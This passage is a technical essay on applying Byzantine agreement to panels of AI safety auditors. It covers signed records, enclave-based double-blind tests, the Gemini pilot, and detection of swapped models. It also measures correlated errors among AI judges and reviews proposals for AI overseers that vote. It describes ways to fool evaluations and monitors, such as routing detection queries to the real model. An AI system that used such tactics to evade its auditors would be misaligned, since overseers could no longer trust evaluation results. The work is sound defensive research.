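Trimming, which drops the f lowest and f highest scores, keeps the mean of the rest within the honest range, but the table shows that this mean can still fall on either side of the threshold. A range of all scores contains every honest score, but one dishonest auditor can make it too wide to be useful. The trimmed range stays within the honest range but may exclude the honest score that matters most, as it excludes B's 82.7 if D reports 0.

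Allowing a "disputed" verdict gives D less power than reporting any single number would. D can turn a two-to-one split among the honest auditors into a dispute, but it can't make the honest minority win. If the three honest auditors agree, their verdict stands. The same holds for any panel of at least 3f + 1 members that requires n − f votes for a verdict, because any verdict then has more than f honest supporters and at most f honest opponents. The rule doesn't protect a panel of three against one liar, because a verdict would need only two votes and the liar could supply one.

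Xu and colleagues designed a procedure with a similar aim. It outputs a result only if that result is certain to be the most common choice among the honest participants, and otherwise it may never finish. A panel that publishes "disputed" does finish, but a regulator must decide beforehand what "disputed" means for the developer. If a disputed model may still be sold, D has achieved its purpose.

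Approximate agreement is another possible publishing rule. Each auditor would publish its own final number, close to the other honest auditors' numbers and within the range of honest measurements. *A Fair and Resilient Decentralized Clock Network for Transaction Ordering* (2023) notes that this can be done without random choices, which is an advantage when messages have no deadline. The rule would suit a panel that only wants to describe a model roughly, but not one that applies a threshold. If the threshold were 80, A could publish 79.6 and B 80.4, and their verdicts would contradict each other. A panel that already holds identical lists doesn't need this rule.

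The full list preserves the most information, and under interactive consistency D can falsify only its own line. If each line also states the method, readers can see that the auditor who measured 82.7 used step-by-step reasoning and detailed instructions, and can judge whether a determined user would do the same. But readers may pick the number they like. A developer could advertise 73.3 while a critic quotes 82.7, both from the same valid certificate.

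The best solution is probably to publish the full list and one verdict, calculated by a rule the panel signed before testing. For four auditors and a danger threshold, the three-vote rule with "disputed" as a third outcome is a sensible choice. Readers who distrust the rule can apply another to the list.

### Making honest results more alike

The closer the honest scores are, the less a dishonest auditor can move the median. After the correction on GSM8K, the American and British scores were 1.6 points apart, so a dishonest third auditor could have moved the median by at most 1.6 points. On SQuAD 2.0, it could have moved the median by up to 9.4 points.

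Much of the difference on SQuAD 2.0 came from decisions the institutes could have agreed on beforehand. The Network discussed preregistration, in which evaluators write down their plans before seeing any results. An audit panel would have to fix the prompt, the number of examples, the length limit, the number of attempts, the scoring program and the treatment of unfinished runs. Each auditor can then sign a hash of this plan, so nobody can change it unnoticed.

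A trial run shows whether the plan is precise enough. In a later exercise of the Network, testers from the United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia first ran two cybersecurity benchmarks with the same settings to check that their set-ups matched. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives those settings as ten samples per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt, and a temperature (the randomness of the model's answers) of 0.7. The testers then varied one setting at a time. One model became less accurate as the temperature rose, while the other hardly changed. A panel could do a trial run on an older model, where a leaked result would do no harm, and settle its differences before the real test.

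The testers also found faults in the virtual machines (simulated computers) on which the agents worked. Agents ran into these faults in 13–40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable by other means, but the faults may have lowered the scores. A fault in only one auditor's machines will lower the score that auditor measures for no visible reason. If all the auditors copy the same machines, their scores will agree but may all be too low.

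Identical settings make the scores easier to compare but not necessarily more accurate, and they may prevent a skilled auditor from finding the prompt that brings out a dangerous ability. Baek and colleagues deliberately kept their pipelines different to observe the same problem under different conditions. A panel could ask every auditor for one result with the common settings, to help find mistakes, and another with the auditor's own best method, to show what the model can do. The second test adds work but can reuse most of the tasks and tools from the first.

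### Bug or lie

Before the institutes shared their code, Singapore's 89.9 on GSM8K looked the same as a deliberately false report. An auditor whose software departs from the agreed procedure counts as faulty, just as a lying auditor does, so a panel that assumes at most one faulty auditor (f = 1) cannot tolerate another once one auditor has such a bug.

Suppose A measures 96.4, B reports 89.9 because of a bug, and C lies. The median of three reports is safe with one faulty auditor, but here there are two. C can place the median anywhere between 89.9 and 96.4, although the model's real score is near the top of that range. If the threshold is 95, C again decides the verdict. Finding B's bug before publication removes most of C's power over the result.

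Shared transcripts are the best way to find out why honest auditors' results differ. If auditor B gives auditor A the model's complete answers, A can run its own scoring program on them. Correct answers that B's program marked as wrong point to a faulty program, and answers that stop mid-sentence point to a length limit. The auditors should read everyone's transcripts, including those behind the scores that look right. If they examine only the outlier, they will tend to correct results towards the majority even when the majority is wrong.

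Honest auditors can score the same transcript differently. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI judges and human annotators disagreed about whether an agent had passed a safety test. UK AISI gives average disagreement rates of about 23% and 28% for the two judges. Baek and colleagues found much better agreement with narrow factual criteria. Their judge and the human reviewers differed on 3 of 408 judgements in Singapore's sample and on 18 of 408 in Korea's.

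Some of those differences were matters of interpretation. In one case an agent had to summarise software problems without revealing sensitive data, but it read only their titles and never saw the data. The judge counted this as safe, while the human reviewer thought the agent's ability to protect the data had not been tested. Two honest auditors could disagree about this indefinitely without either having a bug to fix. Their only options are to agree on a rule for such cases or to publish both scores.

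Transcripts are less useful against an auditor who has chosen its method dishonestly. If C wants a low score, it can use a basic prompt without examples, as the British institute did for good reasons, and every transcript will still be genuine. A signed plan makes this harder, because C would have to explain why it changed the prompt. C could also run the test five times and submit only the worst run, or invent transcripts. The developer's logs might reveal the extra runs, but the developer has its own interest in the score.

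Another auditor can repeat a random sample of C's tasks with C's code and settings. The answers won't all match if the model's output is partly random, but the scores can be compared statistically. With 100 pass-or-fail tasks and a true score near 80%, the repeated score will usually fall within about eight points of the true one. This check would probably detect that C had lowered its result by 15 points, but not by three, which is enough to change the verdict when the model is close to the threshold.

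Each auditor should sign its first score and a hash of its transcripts before it sees anyone else's results. Otherwise, C can wait to see which score would suit it and then claim to have found a bug whose fix produces that score. An auditor may correct its score afterwards, but the record should show both numbers and the reason, much as the Network printed Singapore's 96.2 with the note that it had been 89.9. The others can then run the old and new scoring programs on the same transcripts to check whether the stated bug accounts for the whole change. If it doesn't, the panel still cannot prove that C lied, but it can refuse the correction and publish C's original score with the objection next to it.

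## Checking that every auditor tested the same model

The auditors can share their plans, code and transcripts and still test different systems, because the developer controls the model they query. The developer can give one auditor an older version, turn on stricter safeguards for another, or give all of them a model that differs from the one it sells.

Lamport and colleagues discuss a similar weakness in computers whose processors all rely on one sensor. They treat the sensor as the reporter and have the processors exchange what they received until they all hold the same reading. But "a faulty input device may provide meaningless input values", and the exchange only ensures that every processor uses the same value. For important readings they recommend several separate sensors, such as multiple radars in a missile defence system. A panel can't follow this advice, because only the developer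 has the model.

Auditors may test different versions of a model even if the developer is honest. One may test before a routine update and another after it, just as two processors that read a clock as it advances may get different times. The developer should therefore freeze one version for the whole test period.

### Why the auditors' exchange misses a second model

Suppose model M crosses the danger threshold. The developer gives M to auditor A but a weaker version to B, C and D. A measures 1 and the others measure 0. They exchange signed reports, all finish with the list (1, 0, 0, 0), and publish "does not cross" under the three-out-of-four rule. No auditor is faulty, since each reported honestly on the model it was given, and the procedure satisfies all its guarantees.

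More rounds of messages would not help, because B, C and D would have received the same reports if all four had tested the weaker model and A had lied about its result. They would probably suspect A, even though A was the only auditor who tested the real model. A's transcripts would contain better answers, but a better prompt could also explain those.

### Comparing signed identifiers

The auditors can at least make the developer commit to one model. Before testing, the developer signs a statement with the model's name, a hash of its weights (the numbers that training produced) and a hash of a file that lists the system prompt, safeguards, tools and routing rules. It sends the statement to every auditor, and they forward it to one another as in SM(1), with the developer as the reporter. If A and B received different hashes, all the honest auditors find out before anyone spends weeks testing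 the wrong model.

Without signatures, three auditors and the developer could run OM(1), which tolerates only one faulty participant. If the developer were dishonest, the protocol could not tolerate a faulty auditor as well. Signatures remove this one-fault limit.

Readers need the identifier too, as a public ranking showed in April 2025. Meta advertised its new Llama 4 Maverick with a score of 1417 on LMArena, where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The announcement, reproduced in Willison's *Llama 4*, attributes the score to an "experimental chat version". A press report in the AI Incident Database adds that Meta had optimised this version "for conversationality" and that the public could not get it. LMArena changed its policies and said that Meta should have made this clearer. It also released more than 2,000 comparisons, in which the experimental version gave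 longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The released version came 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

The votes were a fair measure of the model the voters saw. Meta had disclosed in small print that this model differed from the released one, and a reader who compared the two names could have noticed the word "Experimental" in the tested model's full name. Meta had also tested 27 private variants before the release, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. If a developer must sign one hash before testing, it cannot wait for the scores before choosing a variant.

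But the developer can sign the hash of M for all four auditors and still send B's prompts to a weaker model. B has only API access, so it cannot compute the hash of the model that answered. An auditor who receives the weights can compute it, but developers rarely share them. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator that has received unencrypted frontier weights in order to keep its test questions secret. The panel therefore needs a way to check that the machine producing the answers is running the model with the signed hash.

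### Running the test inside an enclave

A secure enclave is a trusted execution environment, closed even to the computer's owner, that can also prove to outsiders which software it is running. Trask and colleagues describe a test in which the developer's weights and the auditor's prompts meet inside an enclave and stay hidden from the other side:

1. The chip maker burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private key from them, and the maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
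2. As the enclave starts, it hashes each layer of software, from the firmware and operating system to the program that will run the test. Each layer hashes the next one before passing control to it.
3. The enclave creates a fresh pair of keys for encrypted connections. It then issues a report, signed with a key that the chip maker vouches for, which contains the hashes and the new public key.
4. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hashes with the values it expects. It also checks that the report contains a random number it has just sent, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.
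5. If everything matches, the auditor sends its encrypted prompts and scoring code. The developer makes the same checks and sends the weights and the code that runs the model.
6. Both sides approve the code. The enclave runs it and releases the result to whichever side they have agreed should receive it.

The expected values in step 4 are useful only if the auditor knows what software they stand for. Ideally, the software's source is public and anyone who compiles it gets an identical file, and therefore the same hash. Then one honest person can expose a substituted program by compiling the source and getting a different hash.

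Both sides may also want to hide parts of their code. The proposed solution lets them black out those parts while the enclave confirms that the hidden code calls only functions on an approved list. If none of those functions can send data out, the auditor can accept the hidden code without reading it.

The hashes in step 2 identify the software but not the weights, which the developer sends later. A panel should therefore require the approved program to hash the weights and settings when they arrive, and to sign that hash together with the hash of the prompts and the result. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes a similar bundle for public agencies that use AI to assess grant applications. It links the original application, the cleaned-up text the model received, the model, the scoring rules and the output. Bicakci stresses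 that the bundle proves only which model processed which input, not that the assessment was fair or correct.

Such bundles let auditors A, B, C and D each use their own secret prompts and still check that they tested the same weights. If B's bundle contains a different hash, B's score doesn't belong in the same record.

After the release, customers also need to check that they are using the audited model. *Attestable Audits* (Beresford, 2025) proposes publishing enclave-certified results in a public registry so that they can. For this to work, the developer must also run its public service in enclaves, which is becoming feasible. Bicakci describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in an enclave and lets anyone check which versions of the model, software and system prompt are approved.

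### The Gemini pilot of August 2026

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap commercial model, in an enclave. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it first, with unused prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute then ran a separate evaluation with its own secret prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

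The two institutions never saw the weights, and Google saw neither the prompts nor the responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software for submitting and approving each side's code, had tried the method in 2024 with Anthropic and the British institute, but only with GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. The new pilot showed that a developer and an evaluator would trust the method with real secrets. Trask and colleagues put the added computation below 5% and name legal agreements and code review as the main obstacles.

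The pilot is weaker evidence that an enclave can catch a dishonest developer. Trask and colleagues report three gaps:

- Gemini depended on proprietary code that the team could not replace within the project, so nobody outside Google could inspect or restrict all of it. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash, because each build requires private signing keys.
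- Google's own services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running.

An enclave is meant to protect its users unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the developer, so an auditor who suspected Google of swapping the model would have had to rely on Google's services to rule it out. This matters less if the auditor only wants to keep its questions from leaking by accident into future training data, which was the pilot's main purpose.

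The partners published the method but no safety score. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers from its own run, then gave Google a confidential report, according to MINT Research. The pilot did not produce a joint record and was not intended to. The two institutions used different prompts to study different harms, so even published scores would not have measured the same thing.

A panel could use the same set-up with a few additions. The auditors would run one common set of tasks alongside their secret ones, compare the hashes of the weights from every run, and exchange their signed scores before anyone published.

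### Detecting a swapped model from its answers

An auditor who has only API access must infer the model's identity from its answers. Most tests for doing so were designed for people who buy access through resellers and may pay for an expensive model but receive a cheap one. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a survey of unofficial services in which about 46% of the endpoints (the addresses where customers send requests) failed an identity check.

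*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that asks a model to pick a number, letter or colour. Models pick some answers more often than others, and these preferences differ even between closely related models. The method sends five such questions 50 times each and compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted source. For each question, a chi-squared test measures how unlikely the difference would be if both sets of answers came from the same model. The method then combines the five results into one.

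Zhang and colleagues also ask for random numbers and strings, but they look for a service that diverts only some requests to another model. They use a small trial to work out how many questions the full test needs. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, uses answers to ordinary prompts instead. It runs the claimed model to calculate how unlikely each answer would be coming from that model. It then adjusts for the provider's settings and counts the answers that are still implausible.

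| Test | Share of answers swapped | Requests | False alarms | Swaps detected | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | All | 250 | Set to 5% | Nearly all | Answers from a trusted copy |
| Zhang and colleagues | 30% | Set by a trial | 1.7% | 85% on average, for models that the test can tell apart | Answers from a trusted copy and from likely substitutes |
| *API-TAIL* | 10% | 200 | At most 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings | The claimed model's weights |

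Miao and colleagues report more than 99.5% correct decisions for each of four models they examined closely. However, 15 of the 16 cases behind each average are swaps, so the test could still raise a false alarm in 5% of honest cases. *API-TAIL* did much better than two older tests, which detected none of the 10% swaps in the same comparison. But *API-TAIL* also detected none when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform with default settings. A developer trying to mislead a panel might well use its previous release.

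A panel lacks the trusted copy that these tests require, since the developer under suspicion owns the official service. The auditors can still compare the answers they each receive. Each auditor could collect 1,000 answers to each of the five questions, and the full set cost between 6 and 96 cents for the four models that Miao and colleagues priced. Four auditors form six pairs, so a 5% false-alarm rate per pair would give the panel up to a 30% chance of at least one false alarm. To hold that chance to about 5%, the panel should set the rate for each pair at about 0.8%. After the release, an auditor can open an ordinary customer account and compare the public model's answers with the stored ones.

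A developer can evade the tests more easily than a reseller can. Miao and colleagues note that a service can recognise the test questions and send only those to the right model. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which researchers trained a weaker model to imitate another model's pattern of answers. A developer could also serve the real model for everything except hacking tasks.

The auditors should therefore compare results on the audit's own tasks as well. They can repeat one another's tasks as they would to check a suspicious score, except that A runs B's tasks and code through A's account. If A's score is much higher than B's, the difference probably comes from the access rather than B's methods. Detecting a small difference takes many tasks, since even with 1,000 tasks and a true score near 80%, two honest runs will usually agree only to within 3.5 points. The auditors can also send all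 their requests through one shared account in random order, which makes it harder for the developer to single out B. Whoever runs the account could alter the answers, so the developer should sign each one.

A test can fail even when nobody is being deceptive. Zhang and colleagues compared 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model, and their test flagged 14 of them. The causes were quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory, and differences in the low-level programs on the chips. Such a result gives a panel reason to ask the developer what it changed and to repeat the affected runs.

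### Replaying the test in public

Outsiders could check the panel's work if they could rerun the test on a model the developer had committed to in advance. The developer would include the model's hash in the model's public name, and an enclave would record the complete test with all the transcripts. The developer would also deposit a copy of the model with a third party, which would release it once a condition fixed beforehand was met, such as freely available models having overtaken it in every dangerous ability the auditors track. Anyone could then hash the released copy, compare the hash with the one in the record and repeat the test.

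The check might come years after customers started using the model, so it would do more to deter a lie than to protect anyone from it. The repeated answers may also differ from the old ones, since the model's output is partly random and, as Miao and colleagues point out, the provider's servers add further variation. *API-TAIL* processes one answer at a time, with programs that always calculate in the same order, so it gets identical numbers every time it scores the same text. A panel could run its whole test similarly and record the random seeds, but the result might then differ slightly from what customers get.

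Outsiders may not need identical answers. Once they have the released weights, they can use the method of *API-TAIL* to calculate whether that model could plausibly have written the old transcripts. This would work even for a panel that had only API access, provided the auditors kept their transcripts and the developer had signed the hash. The test would still have the same difficulty detecting a closely related model.

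A zero-knowledge proof would avoid both the wait and the release of the weights. It proves mathematically that the committed model produced a particular answer, and anyone can check it without seeing the model. Bicakci thinks such proofs still require too much computation for models with tens of billions of parameters.

For now, a replay scheme depends on the companies that make the chips. If a chip's secrets leak, or its maker mishandles the keys for its certificates, someone could sign a convincing report for a machine that is not an enclave. The lowest layers of the chip's software are also closed, so auditors have to trust the maker's account of them. Four auditors could reduce this risk by running two tests on Intel processors and two on AMD processors, so that a leak at one company would cast doubt on only half the results. All four might still depend on NVIDIA, which made the graphics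 chip that ran Gemini in the pilot.

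## Choosing f when auditors share funders, tools and blind spots

A flaw in NVIDIA's chips could cast doubt on all four auditors' results at once, even though the panel planned for only one fault. The theorems take f as given. They hold even if the faulty auditors collude, as long as there are no more than f of them, but they don't give the probability that more than f will fail. A panel that sets f to the largest number its size allows has not considered that risk.

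### The chance of more than f faults

Suppose each auditor independently has a 10% chance of being faulty. On a panel of four, the chance of no faults is 65.6% and the chance of exactly one is 29.2%, which leaves 5.2% for two or more. If we add a 5% chance of an event that corrupts every auditor, such as a threat that all of them give in to, the chance of two or more faults rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.052, or about 10%. The 10% and 5% inputs are invented to illustrate how much a shared cause can matter.

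| Auditors (n) | Faults tolerated (f) | Needs signatures and a reliable deadline? | Chance of more than f faults if independent | With a 5% shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | Yes | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| 4 | 1 | No | 5.2% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 1 | No | 8.1% | 12.7% |
| 5 | 2 | Yes | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 6 | 1 | No | 11.4% | 15.9% |
| 7 | 2 | No | 2.6% | 7.4% |
| 7 | 3 | Yes | 0.3% | 5.3% |

If f stays at 1, adding a fifth and sixth auditor raises the risk of exceeding it, because more auditors might fail. Raising f along with n helps, but no panel size brings the last column below 5%. In a panel of 100 that tolerates 33 faults, 34 independent faults would almost never occur, but the shared cause would still defeat the panel one time in 20.

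A good track record is weak evidence that the shared cause is rare. If the true chance of a joint failure is 5% per audit, there is still a 36% chance that 20 audits in a row will pass without one. Ruling out a 5% chance with 95% confidence takes 59 clean audits, and somebody must be able to verify that they were clean. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when software must almost never fail, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

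This arithmetic doesn't cover bribery, because a developer that wants a false record will look for the f + 1 auditors who are easiest to win over instead of picking at random. The panel should therefore also ask how many of its members the developer could pressure, however honest they are on average.

### Shared lies and shared mistakes

Auditors of AI systems have a lot in common. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) points out that the company under audit pays for most third-party audits of algorithms. Even if a regulator paid, the developer would control access to the model.

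| What the auditors share | What could go wrong | Result | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees from the developer | Auditors soften findings to keep the contract | Lies | A regulator or common fund pays |
| Access that the developer grants | Critics fear losing access to the next model | Lies | A legal right of access |
| A service that stores signing keys | An intruder signs for several auditors | False statements in honest auditors' names | Each auditor stores its own key |
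| Test software | One bug lowers every score | Honest mistakes | A second program, written separately |
| An AI model that judges the answers | It passes the same dangerous answers for everyone | Honest mistakes | People check a sample by hand |
| Ideas about what to test | Nobody tries the prompt that works | Honest mistakes | Each auditor also uses its own method |

Auditors who lie or whose keys are stolen count towards f, but those who share a mistake may not. If the panel's plan prescribes a faulty scoring program, an auditor who runs it follows the procedure and so counts as honest in the theory. Suppose all four auditors use an AI judge that overlooks successful break-ins. They all report 0, so the validity rule requires the verdict "does not cross", and the panel certifies it with four valid signatures. Their reports agree, so nothing prompts them to look for the error, and planning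 for a higher f would not have helped.

This risk gives each auditor another reason to run a second test with its own best method. The two kinds of cause can also combine, since an auditor that notices the judge's blind spot may keep quiet to protect its next contract.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Separate organisations can make the same mistakes even when they share no tools. The best-known evidence comes from N-version programming, in which several people write the same program independently and a vote among the programs is supposed to hide any single error. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether the errors are independent.

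Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million new cases and compared their results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

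Six programs never failed, and the others were right more than 99% of the time. At these rates, if failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and a program from California failed in all of those cases.

About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused the shared faults. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people who work separately make mistakes in the same places. Auditors could likewise all miss the same dangerous ability if it is hard to bring out.

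The experiment covered one small task, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming attacked it, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misstating its methods and findings. The original conclusion was only that voting may still help, but less than it would if the versions failed independently. The question is topical again because language models make extra versions cheap to write, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) observes.

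### How many independent opinions a panel provides

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply this line of research to audits of AI agents. They grade an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three axes:

- **Principal:** who controls and pays the auditor.
- **Substrate:** which technical components, such as the underlying model and tools, the auditor shares with the system it audits.
- **Evidence:** who could have altered the records without anyone noticing.

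An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. Even an auditor appointed by a regulator gets 0 if it relies on the audited model to do the checking. An auditor who won't disclose its components gets at most 1 for substrate, because "unknown is not independent".

To express shared blind spots as a number, they use the correlation ρ between two auditors' mistakes. It is 0 if the mistakes are independent and 1 if the auditors always miss the same things. Suppose A and B each examine 100 planted failures and each miss 10. Independence predicts that they will both miss about one. If they both miss five, then

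ρ = (0.05 − 0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 0.44.

Averaging n auditors' results cancels out less error when ρ is high. The variance of the average is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n times that of a single auditor, while for m independent auditors it would be 1/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of auditors:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

| Correlation (ρ) | 3 auditors | 4 auditors | 7 auditors | Limit for any number |
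|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 10 |
| 0.20 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 5 |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

These figures describe how much evidence the panel's results provide, and they don't belong in the formula n ≥ 3f + 1. Seven auditors who provide only as much evidence as 2.1 independent opinions can still reach agreement when two of them lie.

The value of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which reports a measured correlation of 0.391 among nine AI judges and 2.18 effective votes. The judges, language models from seven model families, decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers on 1,000 items with the majority view of 100 people. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite the result as roughly two independent votes and work backwards from "two" to a correlation of 0.44.

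All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one in the whole set. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single judge at 71.8%, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. The average correlation was 0.39 between families and 0.44 within them, and the most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. A second kind of task, choosing the better of two answers, also gave about two effective votes.

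Some of the measured errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes. The models are no longer the newest, and none of the tasks was an audit, so 0.39 is not an estimate for audit organisations. It is still a good reason not to treat four auditors' AI judges as four independent checks just because they come from four companies.

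### Is there a floor?

Ghanem and Al-Bander also use a common-cause model from reliability engineering. With probability γ, a shared component makes every auditor miss a problem. Otherwise each misses it independently with probability q. All k auditors then miss it with probability

γ + (1 − γ)q^k,

which never falls below γ, however large the panel. The 5% floor in the first table arises in the same way.

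If each auditor misses 10% of problems and ρ is 0.44, this common-cause model gives a floor of about 4.6%. With Kohli's measured correlation, the floor would be about 4.2%. But the same miss rate and ρ also fit a model with no floor, in which problems differ only in difficulty. In that model, nine auditors all miss a problem 0.94% of the time, compared with 4.64% in the common-cause model. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore treat 4.6% as an upper bound, and credit this correction to a researcher who replicated their calculations.

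Results from pairs of auditors can't show which model is right, because both models predict the same number of joint misses for two auditors. An audit panel could plant known failures in a set of transcripts, give the set to at least three auditors, and count how many of the planted failures all of them miss. The panel would need to plant many failures to detect a small floor.

The paper's most striking percentages come from assumptions rather than measurements. In its main example, an internal team audits an AI agent with a second agent built on the same model family. For two kinds of fault, the team finds and reports 5.9% of those the first agent missed. Ghanem and Al-Bander get that figure by assuming that 90% of the second agent's misses have a shared cause and that the team reports 60% of what it finds. Other plausible values give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The result for two further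 kinds of fault is zero whatever these values are, because Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that such faults can't be found in records that the operator can rewrite. The formula for effective auditors doesn't need these assumed values, but a panel still has to measure ρ before using it.

### Proposals to let AI overseers vote

Several researchers have proposed using Byzantine agreement to supervise AI with other AI. In *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, deVadoss and Artzt (2025) propose running 3f + 1 AI modules side by side and acting only when enough of them agree, so four modules would tolerate one fault. They compare this to the Space Shuttle, where four computers could outvote one that disagreed.

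The theory supports part of this, because a single faulty module among the four can't make the others act on different decisions. deVadoss and Artzt recognise that identical modules could all fail in the same way, so they recommend different designs, training data and suppliers. They assume this works well enough, but Kohli's results suggest that different suppliers are not enough. In one of deVadoss and Artzt's examples, four of a car's five modules identify an object as a harmless plastic bag, one identifies it as a person, and the car drives on. If the four had learned from similar pictures and shared a blind spot, the same vote would overrule the only module that was right.

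*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network in which programs, language models and human experts check the steps of an AI system's reasoning. Each checker deposits money, the amount of which determines the weight of its vote, and a step passes if it gets 66% of the weight. The paper reports 72.4% accuracy, 4 to 18 points better than the methods compared with the network, and says the network withstands 20% corrupt participants.

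The checkers vote by commit-then-reveal, like the exchange of hashed scores that would keep a liar from tailoring its score to shift the median. A checker that publishes its hash but refuses to reveal its vote loses its deposit for that round. The hashes stop a checker from copying the others, and the penalty discourages it from withdrawing once it sees how the vote is going. An audit panel needs such a penalty too, or at least a rule that refusals be published. But commit-then-reveal doesn't make the votes independent. Two auditors with the same faulty judge will commit to the same wrong answer without seeing each other's vote, and two who have taken the same bribe can agree on their answers in advance.

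Huang and colleagues state that their analysis assumes independent errors. It also assumes that the language models never act maliciously, which is a strong assumption for a system that oversees AI. They also make a mistake in an example where five human experts each have a 10% chance of being malicious, the honest ones are wrong 30% of the time, and four correct votes are needed. They report an 84.7% chance of success, but their formula gives about 39%.

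The payment rule could make shared errors worse. The network counts a vote as correct if it agrees with the consensus, and may fine anyone who disagrees. An expert who spots a mistake that everyone else has missed could lose money by reporting it, so an audit panel should not tie auditors' fees to agreement with the consensus.

### Listing who could fail together

A panel can list the groups of auditors that might fail together instead of choosing a single f. *Asymmetric Distributed Trust* (Cachin and Tackmann, 2019) describes this approach, which goes back to Malkhi and Reiter and, independently, to Hirt and Maurer. Two auditors with the same funder form a group, and an auditor with no such ties is a group of one. The panel assumes that only one group will fail at a time.

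Without a reliable deadline, safe certificates are possible exactly when no three groups of auditors that might each fail together include the whole panel. The panel must be able to publish without any one group, so two certificates might share only the auditors outside two groups. If a third group contained all of those auditors, its members could sign two contradictory records. When any f of the n auditors might fail together, three groups include at most 3f auditors, so the condition becomes n > 3f. This condition is also enough for Byzantine agreement itself, according to *Asymmetric Grid Quorum Systems for Heterogeneous Processes* (2025).

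| Panel | Auditors with a shared cause | Three groups that include the most auditors | Left over | Condition met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–D | None | A; B; C | D | Yes |
| A–D | A and B | A, B; C; D | Nobody | No |
| A–E | A and B | A, B; C; D | E | Yes |
| A–F | A and B; C and D; E and F | A, B; C, D; E, F | Nobody | No |
| A–G | A, B and C; D and E | A, B, C; D, E; F | G | Yes |

A panel of four auditors cannot tolerate a pair with the same funder, but a panel of five can, even though the fifth auditor adds no fault tolerance when the panel only counts faults. The panel of seven can tolerate the joint failure of A, B and C, although without a deadline it could not tolerate three arbitrary faults.

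Readers then have to check who signed as well as how many signed. On the panel of five, the signatures of C, D and E are enough, because the panel must be able to publish if A and B both fail, but those of A, B and C are not. The panel can print the valid combinations next to its list of public keys.

With signatures and a reliable deadline, it is enough that no two groups together include the whole panel, which corresponds to n > 2f. Four auditors are then enough even if A and B share a funder, and readers can accept any two signatures except those of A and B together.

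Cachin and Tackmann also let each participant keep its own list, since A may distrust a colleague whom D trusts. For any two participants, however, one group from each list plus a group that both consider possible must never together include everybody. Cachin and Tackmann cite an analysis of Ripple, a payment network whose members choose whom to trust, which found that the network's procedure could get stuck unless all members chose the same list. A small panel would do better to agree on one list before testing and include every tie that any member considers serious.

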